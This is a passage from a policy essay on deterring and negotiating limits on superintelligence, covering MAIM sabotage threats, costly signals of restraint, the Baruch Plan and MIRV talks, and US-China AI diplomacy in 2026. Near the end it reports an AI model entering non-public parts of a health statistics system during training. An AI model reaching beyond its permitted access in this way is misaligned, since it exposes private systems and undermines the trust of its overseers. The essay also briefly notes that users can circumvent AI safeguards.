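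Abecassis expects sabotage to delay a project without ending it, because developers can restart from their last good copy. In the war games described in the essay, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, and both kept developing AI, but more slowly.

Another objection is that a state which gives up its project loses roughly what it would lose to sabotage, so it might as well try. Suppose success is worth 100 to a state and the project costs 5. If sabotage only destroys the project, racing is worthwhile unless sabotage works more than 95% of the time. If the attacker also inflicts damage worth 50 whenever it stops the project, that threshold falls to about 63%. But damage on that scale could mean attacking targets unrelated to AI, which is more likely to start a war.

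Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. Protecting a project against sabotage takes money and time, which slows it down. If the rival ignores warnings and builds heavily protected sites, other states have better evidence of what it intends. This answer is reasonable while AI development depends on a few enormous data centres, but it will be weaker if, as the earlier figures suggest, a dangerous training run soon needs only a tenth as many chips.

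Protecting AI projects from sabotage could also leave states with only more violent ways to threaten them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that if the projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, states could threaten them only with missile strikes. They consider this situation dangerously unstable.

Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses what made nuclear deterrence work. Secure second-strike forces allowed a leader who doubted a warning to wait, but a leader who waits under MAIM may lose the chance to act. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with the sabotage they expect without it, which would have no agreed limits or warnings. Critics who instead expect rivals to mostly leave each other's AI projects alone therefore see MAIM as adding a danger.

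### Delaney's estimate

Delaney breaks the prediction that MAIM will restrain the United States into three premises, with a probability for each:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70%).
- If so, China will take action that delays American AI by at least six months (60%).
- If both of these hold, the United States will back down instead of risking a world war (60%).

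Multiplying them gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%. The same numbers also give the chances of the other outcomes:

| Outcome | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| China doesn't expect to lose nearly all its power | 30% |
| China expects this but doesn't cause a six-month delay | 28% |
| China causes the delay and the United States refuses to back down | 17% |
| China causes the delay and the United States backs down | 25% |

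On these figures, if China acted, there would be a 40% chance that the United States would refuse to back down. A refusal wouldn't necessarily lead to war, but 40% is a high risk for a policy meant to keep the peace.

Delaney describes the premises as "largely independent". Multiplying their probabilities doesn't require independence if each estimate assumes that the earlier premises are true. Delaney words them this way, but it is hard to do consistently. For example, China is more likely to act if it expects the United States to give way. China acting would therefore be some evidence that the United States will give way, so the last figure should be higher than an estimate of how likely the United States is to give way in general.

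The product also leaves out the best result for MAIM, in which the United States takes the threat seriously and never races. Delaney mentions this possibility, but the second premise counts only cases in which China causes an actual delay. The product is also sensitive to small changes in the three estimates, which are personal judgements. Raising all three by ten percentage points gives 39%, and lowering them by ten gives 15%.

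### Making sabotage matter less

Mazarr, Frelinger and Mueller, all RAND researchers, would rather make countries harder to hurt. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, keep investing so that neither falls decisively behind, and protect their infrastructure. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise want a more resilient AI industry and better ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to slow AI down.

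Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no single moment would let one country dominate. If so, a state has time to adapt and doesn't need to attack. But resilience may not be enough if AI improves very suddenly.

Resilience can also make a treaty harder to enforce. If the treaty relies on the threat of sabotage, outsiders must be able to stop AI projects, but Mazarr wants to disperse and protect those projects. Governments could partly reconcile these aims by protecting power grids, hospitals and nuclear command systems while leaving the largest training sites open to sabotage. They would still have to worry about thieves and terrorists at those sites.

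### Promising not to use a lead

Threats don't reassure a state that keeps to the treaty but fears what its rival will do after getting ahead. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their survival. A promise alone is easy to make, so they look for signals that would require the United States to give something up.

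Costly signals can be divided into four kinds, according to when the country bears the cost. Suppose an aggressive leading state values dominating its rival at 100 and holding back at 0, and sends a signal that costs 30.

| Signal | When the state pays | Example | Payoff if it dominates | Payoff if it holds back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that would damage its reputation if broken | 70 | 0 |
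| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Spending now on making AI systems follow published rules | 70 | −30 |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Continuing to pay for that work | 70 | −30 |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it gets the money back if it keeps its promise | Leaving assets with a third party | 70 | 0 |

At a cost of 30, the aggressive state dominates its rival in every case. If the cost rises to 110, tying hands and reducible costs make it hold back, because dominating is worth −10 and holding back is worth 0. Sunk and instalment costs don't change its choice, because it bears them whether or not it dominates.

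Sunk and instalment costs wouldn't help distinguish a peaceful state from an aggressive one on its way to a DSA, because the aggressive state has even more reason to avoid being attacked and so would also accept them and wait.

Two further problems make all these signals less believable. One, which Patell and Guest call the **power-shift problem**, is that a loss that would deter a state today may not deter it once it is far more powerful. If the United States deposited a tenth of its annual output with a third party and AI then made its economy ten times larger, the deposit would be worth only a hundredth of its annual output, and losing it would hardly matter.

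The other is the **type-shift problem**, which is that a peaceful state may become aggressive. A president who sincerely promises restraint may lose the next election to somebody who wants to use the advantage. In Patell and Guest's model, the rival stays peaceful only if

*p* ≤ *c*/*V*

where *p* is the chance that a peaceful leading state turns aggressive, *c* is what war would cost the rival and *V* is what the rival would lose by being dominated. If *c* is 20 and *V* is 100, the rival can accept a chance of up to 20%. Suppose each election brings a 10% chance of an aggressive government that stays in power. The total chance is 19% after two elections and 27% after three, so even a completely sincere promise would reassure the rival for only two elections.

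Doubt about the technology makes reassurance easier. If the rival sees only a 50% chance that the other state will get a DSA, it can accept a 40% chance of that state turning aggressive. Patell and Guest therefore think restraint is much more feasible when rivals are uncertain. The promise also needn't last for ever if the rival expects to catch up.

### Removing the ability to dominate

A stronger approach is to make domination very difficult or impossible, even for a government that wants it. Patell and Guest call such measures foreclosure guarantees. A state might build AI systems that can't design decisive weapons, or that refuse to help anyone use them against another country. But users often get AI systems to do things their developers have forbidden. A system good at general research might produce a useful weapon by accident, or help build a successor that doesn't refuse. The rival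 would still have to make sure there were no hidden AI systems.

Patell and Guest also discuss "active shields", weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks. The owner might fake an attack to unlock such a weapon, and an enemy might hide a real attack to keep it locked. A weapon that shuts down when it crosses a certain border would be simpler, because it only has to detect its own location. Neither kind would reassure a rival much if its owner also had plenty of ordinary weapons.

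Most of the measures the United States could take soon to reassure rivals would not last if it gained a large lead. It could give Congress more say over the use of force, appoint officials known for restraint and write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules for its AI systems. These measures would make an attack politically harder, but a later government could reverse them. New rules for AI-derived weapons might even alarm rivals by suggesting that the United States expected to have such weapons soon.

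Keeping AI chips abroad looks more durable. The United States could use the chips remotely, while the country that held them could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. Losing the chips would remain a large penalty as AI became more valuable, as long as enough of them stayed abroad. If 40% of US chips are abroad and the United States then quadruples its total by adding chips only at home, the share abroad falls to 10%, so the agreement would have to cover new chips too. The host country would also need to act before American forces could take the chips back.

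Active shields and automatic shutdown systems could also keep working after one side gains a large lead, if they covered most of the important weapons and AI systems and the side that fell behind could check that nobody had bypassed them. Nobody has yet built systems good enough for this, and Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would currently accept such limits on its sovereignty. For now, reassurance probably works best while the lead is still small.

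### Parity, shared benefits and joint development

The leading state could also prevent a large gap from opening, share what it gains or develop AI together with its rival.

To keep capabilities level, the leader gives up its lead, perhaps by slowing down until the laggard catches up or by providing it with chips or models. The laggard can trust this arrangement because it has its own AI and doesn't depend on the leader's goodwill. If power never shifts, there is also no reason for preventive war.

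Two countries with equally capable models would still be unequal if one had more compute. With five times as much, it could run five times as many copies, including copies that do AI research. An agreement on parity would therefore have to limit compute too. Patell and Guest point to work by Aarne and Petrie on chips with built-in controls, which could preserve a balance between countries even if one would otherwise pull ahead, but might take several years to develop. Parity could also put dangerous AI in more hands, unless both sides keep their AI at a level they can control.

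A leader that shares benefits gives up some money, medicines or access to its AI but keeps its military advantage, which makes the deal easier for the leader to accept but harder for the laggard to trust. A government that supplies AI services can switch them off in a dispute. It can't take back the formula for a medicine after publishing it, but the medicine won't help the other country defend itself. Gifts that make the laggard stronger, such as chips on its own territory, would reassure it most, but the leader will least want to give these. Shared benefits can still make a peaceful future more attractive to the laggard, giving it more to lose by going to war.

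In joint development, the leader gives up its secrets and its sole control over the AI. The laggard's scientists would work on the project and see what the AI could do, which is much better evidence than a promise. The system could also require approval from both governments before use. But a partner might copy the model and leave, or the country hosting the chips might seize them. Dividing the chips between the two countries would reduce the gain from seizing a site. Both sides would also have to rule out secret national projects.

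Parity suits a treaty that bans superintelligence best, since both countries would stop below the same limit and neither would have to share its most sensitive research. The leading country could share some benefits to make up for any remaining gap in compute. A joint project makes more sense if the two governments later decide to go beyond the limit, because by then neither is likely to trust the other to do it alone.

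## Deciding when to negotiate and with whom

Two governments are most likely to accept an equal limit on a technology when neither knows which of them would get ahead without one. But at that stage the danger may look so remote that neither bothers to negotiate. By the time the danger is obvious, one side may have a lead it does not want to give up.

### When both sides would sign

Suppose an equal limit is worth 50 to each side. Without it, the side that gets ahead receives 80 and the other receives nothing. All this applies only if the technology turns out to matter, and negotiating and inspecting cost each side 2 in any case. Let *r* be the chance that the technology matters and *q* a state's chance of getting ahead. The state's gain from the limit is

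*r* × (50 − 80*q*) − 2

| Stage | Chance the technology matters | Stronger side's chance of getting ahead | Stronger side's gain from the limit | Weaker side's gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 5% | 50% | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Middle | 40% | 52% | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Late | 90% | 70% | −7.4 | 21.4 |

Both sides would sign an arms control agreement only in the middle stage. Their beliefs about their odds of getting ahead matter more than the true odds. If each side thinks it has a 65% chance of getting ahead, both will refuse to sign, even though they can't both be right.

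An unequal limit could still work in the late stage. If the technology matters, the stronger side expects 56 without a limit and the weaker side expects 24. Both would therefore be better off with terms worth 62 to the stronger side and 38 to the weaker. But the weaker side would have to accept a lasting disadvantage and trust the stronger side not to demand more later.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States offered to give up its atomic weapons, which no other country had. That January the United Nations set up a commission on atomic energy. The American plan began as a report from a group led by Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, the head of a government power company. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer did much of the thinking behind it.

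The group doubited that inspectors could police national atomic industries. It proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants. A country that built such a plant itself would then be breaking the rules, whatever its stated purpose, and other countries would have time to respond before it had bombs.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen for the task, presented the plan on 14 June 1946. Baruch added that violators must face swift punishment, and that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto that punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the controls were working.

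Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order five days later. Governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them all within three months, and work out the controls afterwards. The Soviet Union would keep its veto.

Baruch's sequence would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its bomb work while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. Even then, only the Americans would have known from experience how to make one. On 1 July, soon after the talks began, the United States tested a bomb at Bikini Atoll.

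The commission approved the American plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan needed Soviet consent to work, and it never took effect. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949.

Truman told Baruch in July 1946 that "we should not under any circumstances throw away our gun" until the rest of the world could not arm. Acheson wrote in his memoirs that the Baruch Plan's language about punishment added nothing to the treaty and would almost certainly prevent the Soviets from accepting it. Oppenheimer later said he had given up hope the day Truman appointed Baruch. Gromyko, in his memoirs, described the plan as a way to keep atomic production in American hands.

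Softer terms might not have helped. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech, and the historian David Holloway argues in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that he would have wanted his own bomb whatever the Americans told him. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr had urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell Stalin about the project before the bomb existed, so that the three leaders could discuss controlling it. They refused, so nobody knows whether an offer made before the monopoly would have done better.

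### The failed ban on MIRVs

The United States first flight-tested missiles with several separately aimed warheads (MIRVs) on 16 August 1968. The Soviet Union had nothing comparable, and the strategic arms talks did not begin until November 1969. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, wanted to halt the tests while there was still time, but the Pentagon wanted MIRVs, partly to get through Soviet missile defences. On 9 April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 to ask President Nixon to propose that both countries suspend deployment of new strategic weapons.

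When the talks resumed in Vienna a week later, both governments proposed a ban on MIRVs, but on very different terms:

| | American proposal | Soviet proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flight tests | Banned | Allowed |
| Production | Allowed | Banned |
| Deployment | Banned | Banned |
| On-site inspection | Required | None |

The American terms would have stopped the Soviet Union from testing MIRVs, which the United States had been testing for more than a year and a half. American factories could have continued to make and store them. The Soviet terms would have let Soviet engineers catch up through testing, and nobody could have checked the ban on production without inspectors. Raymond Garthoff, who served on the American delegation, later criticised the demand for inspectors as one that Moscow was bound to reject.

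A ban on MIRV tests agreed before August 1968 would have been much simpler, because each side could watch for the other's tests from outside and neither would have had a MIRV it could rely on. By June 1970 the United States was putting MIRVs into silos, and SALT I did not limit them.

The Soviet Union began testing its own MIRVs in 1973 and deployed them from about 1975. Its missiles were larger than American ones and could carry more warheads. By the early 1980s it had 308 SS-18s with up to ten warheads each, and American officials feared these could destroy their missiles in their silos. In December 1974 Kissinger, who had advised Nixon during the talks, told reporters, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world". In his memoirs he is less apologetic and stresses how one-sided the Soviet terms were. The United States and Russia agreed to ban MIRVs on land-based missiles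 in the 1993 START II treaty, but it never entered into force.

Even a country with a temporary lead can gain more from an arms limit than from racing. Suppose a limit is worth 5 a year to the leader, while racing is worth 8 a year for five years, until its rival catches up, and 3 a year after that. Over twenty years, the limit is worth 100 and racing 85. But over the first five years, the limit is worth only 25 and racing 40. The limit takes more than twelve years to become the better choice, and few governments plan that far ahead.

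Kissinger's regret should therefore persuade a leader to sign if it expects its rival to catch up. A leader that expects a decisive strategic advantage has no such reason, because its rival would never catch up. Chinese models are roughly three to seven months behind American ones, so Washington's position looks more like its position in 1970, though American officials may not see it that way.

### When rivals have agreed

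*Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) argues that rivals don't need good relations to reach an arms control agreement. They signed SALT I and the Moscow Treaty when relations were fairly good, but the INF Treaty of 1987 came out of a tense period. The INF example is weaker than it looks, because the talks began when relations were bad but succeeded only after relations had improved. A state does need to believe that the other side also benefits from the deal, which is different from trusting it to comply.

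Past cheating need not prevent a new agreement. Washington and Moscow negotiated the INF Treaty and much of START I while the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar was still unresolved. Egel and Vaynman think a treaty can be worth keeping after a violation if it supplies information that is hard to get otherwise. Since at least 2010, the United States had suspected Russia of violating the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly over one another's territory, but it still used information from those flights when Russia moved against Ukraine in 2014.

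Jane Vaynman's dissertation, *Enemies in Agreement* (2014), argued that adversaries are more likely to agree when domestic politics in one of them is volatile, for example after a change of leader or ruling coalition. The other side becomes less sure what kind of adversary it faces, and an agreement with monitoring lets it take advantage of a possible change without relying on it. Gorbachev's rise in 1985 fits this argument well. But the same turnover makes promises less believable, because the next government may drop them.

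Leaders often don't worry enough about the danger to negotiate. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, points out that nuclear war did not seem a real prospect until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. The hotline between Washington and Moscow and the first test ban followed within a year. That kind of concern becomes harder to produce the longer nuclear weapons go unused. Scares also don't always increase governments' interest in arms control. The 1983 NATO exercise Able Archer, which Soviet officials may have mistaken for preparation for an attack, had no obvious effect on it. A government could even conclude from a crisis that nuclear threats work.

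A government may also avoid asking for talks because asking would make it look eager. If Washington seems to need an agreement, Moscow can ask for concessions on Ukraine in return. Weisiger suggests pressure from other countries and international organisations can help a little, because then neither rival has to ask first.

### Can rivals with opposed aims agree at all?

*Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg, 2025) argues that waiting for a better moment to negotiate is pointless. Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official, thinks China and Russia will not accept limits that matter because they are arming to replace the existing international order, which the United States wants to preserve. He cites the strategist Colin Gray's remark that arms control "works best when needed least". For example, the United States could easily reach an agreement with Britain or France but has no use for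 one.

Trachtenberg's main historical example is the ABM Treaty. American officials hoped it would discourage the Soviet Union from building large offensive forces, but the largest Soviet build-up of missiles able to destroy American missiles came after the treaty. He still favours talking to Russia and China, as long as nobody turns the talks into negotiations or expects much from them. He thinks more talking may reveal more disagreement.

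Schelling and Halperin thought enemies could cooperate because countries with opposed aims can still both want to avoid a nuclear war or a costly arms race. Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991. Trachtenberg could answer that Gorbachev's aims had changed by then, which would fit Gray's remark.

The ABM example is less convincing. Much of the Soviet build-up that Trachtenberg describes came from MIRVs, which the two sides had failed to limit in 1970. That build-up is evidence that governments build more of what a treaty leaves out. The Soviet Union did keep to the treaty's main limit.

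His objection is stronger against a freeze that would hold a rising power in second place. China could want to avoid nuclear war as much as anyone and still refuse to stay permanently at about 600 warheads while the United States and Russia keep roughly 4,000 each. Egel and Vaynman think the United States should consider unequal terms and be willing to negotiate over things its rivals fear, such as missile defence. For example, a deal might limit Chinese missiles in exchange for limits on Golden Dome.

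### What Washington and Beijing have agreed about AI

The American and Chinese governments first held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026 they held the first AI dialogue under their trade consultations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi Jinping then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, after which both governments said they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents.

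*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the White House and Chinese State Council statements side by side, and they are nearly identical. The White House calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, while the State Council calls it AI. The White House is using the term for AI in general, so the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is not a negotiation about whether to build superintelligence.

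On 10 November Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said he expected America and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but he did not promise to slow AI development. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

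The next round was due in November. EconoTimes (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November*, reported that the governments had still not announced a date as of 17 November. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Trump said they had agreed that guardrails for AI were good. By early December neither government appeared to have announced a separate round or published results from one. They may have counted the leaders' meeting as the November round.

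Bessent announced one new understanding the day after the meeting, but he described its scope in two ways. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that he said in one sentence that the two leaders had agreed humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made with AI, and in another that the rule covered "major" operations. Drones that pick their own targets would be affected by a rule about every decision but might not be by a rule about major operations. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the rule will work. Xi and President Biden had made a narrower and clearer agreement in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

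Also on 19 November, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin held the first summit of the three largest nuclear powers. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text of their four-point declaration. In the last point, the leaders reaffirm Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no date for it and announced no talks on limiting weapons. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

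| Subject | What the governments agreed in published statements | What one side announced | What remains open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI dialogue | To discuss risks and benefits, with another round due in November | Bessent expected it to cover model testing and human control | Whether a separate round met, and what it produced |
| AI incident channel | To set one up | Bessent said either side could swiftly report a serious incident | Who staffs it, what counts as an incident and what happens next |
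| Military AI | No joint text that either side has publicised | Bessent described an understanding on human involvement | Which decisions it covers and how anyone would check |
| Nuclear risk | To hold a three-way dialogue | China's foreign minister said officials would keep coordinating | Dates, subjects and any limits on weapons |

None of this limits what either country may build. Bessent still wants American companies to stay ahead, and the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The American government is acting like the stronger side in the late stage of the earlier example. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

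### A third nuclear power

Two rivals can settle on equal numbers, but three may find that no set of numbers satisfies them all. Suppose the United States wants as many warheads as Russia and China combined, and Russia wants as many as the United States. Both can get what they want only if China has none. If all three accept equal numbers, the United States must plan for possibly facing two opponents who together have twice its force.

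A new treaty between the United States and Russia would not limit China's stockpile, which has grown by about 65 warheads a year since 2020. At that pace, it would take about fifteen years to reach 1,550, New START's limit on deployed warheads. The treaty could therefore last a decade without China overtaking either party, but it would need a way to adjust its limits if China sped up.

China has consistently refused three-way talks on reductions because its arsenal is so much smaller. Egel and Vaynman think such talks are worth exploring, but warn that terms acceptable to two of the three may be unacceptable to the third. They prefer two-party talks when the problem comes mainly from one state, and wider agreements when the threat could come from anywhere and complying is little burden for most states.

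A limit on the largest AI training runs could start with the United States and China, which have the leading models. Russia would matter more if the limit were part of a bargain over nuclear forces or missile defence. Other countries would have to join soon, since a company could otherwise move its chips to one of them.

### Private companies

When Baruch offered to put atomic energy under international control, the American government controlled all the country's atomic plants. Congress confirmed that monopoly in a law Truman signed in August 1946. By contrast, companies own the leading AI models and most of the chips, and they decide what to train next. The American government would need new laws or contracts to keep a promise about what these companies build. Limits that the companies agree on among themselves, such as those OpenAI proposed in November, would not bind Chinese developers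 or a company that chose not to join.

Companies also control the information, because a developer will usually be the first to know if its model does something alarming. The developer then has to tell its government, and officials have to decide whether to use the channel to Beijing. According to EconoTimes, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics system during a training exercise in June 2026. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed any individual patient's records. A Chinese official who saw an American model do this to a Chinese system might take it for an attack. Nobody has said whether an incident of that size would justify a warning.

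One advantage of private ownership for a treaty is that outsiders often learn more about commercial AI than they did about early atomic work, because company staff can publish research, talk to outside evaluators and change jobs. A government that wanted secrecy could stop much of this.

### Modest first steps

Most specialists who commented on the autumn summits hoped for fairly small results. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026) advised readers to keep their expectations modest. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) thinks keeping a "human in the loop" is necessary but not enough, since the nuclear powers have no agreed definitions and no way to hold one another to the principle. EconoTimes describes suggestions from Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution and Christopher LaRoche, which concentrate on the AI dialogue.

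| Proposed step | Who proposes it | How well the other side could check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The United States and China tell each other before they test ballistic missiles | Nuclear Threat Initiative | Easily, because satellites and radars can detect launches |
| Agree which AI incidents deserve a warning | LaRoche | Partly, because a government could hide an incident inside a laboratory |
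| Exchange technical information that reveals nothing sensitive | Chan | Partly, because each side sees only what the other chooses to share |
| Each country reviews its own nuclear systems for AI risks | Nuclear Threat Initiative | Only from what the country publishes |
| Keep humans in control of nuclear use | Nuclear Threat Initiative and Kimball | Hardly at all without examining command systems |
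| Build in automatic "firebreaks" that block AI actions leading to nuclear escalation | Kimball | Hardly at all without examining command systems |

Governments can take these steps without settling who is ahead, which avoids the problem that defeated the Baruch Plan and the MIRV ban. Giving notice of missile tests looks easiest, because Russia already has such agreements with both the United States and China.

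Weisiger observes that the more Americans stress the importance of a hotline, the more China can show its resolve by not answering. China could also ignore the AI channel in a crisis over Taiwan. Agreeing beforehand which incidents require a call, and testing the line regularly, would make silence harder to use as a signal. It would also give officials from both countries practice in defining terms such as "serious incident" and "advanced model", which they would need for any treaty that set real limits.
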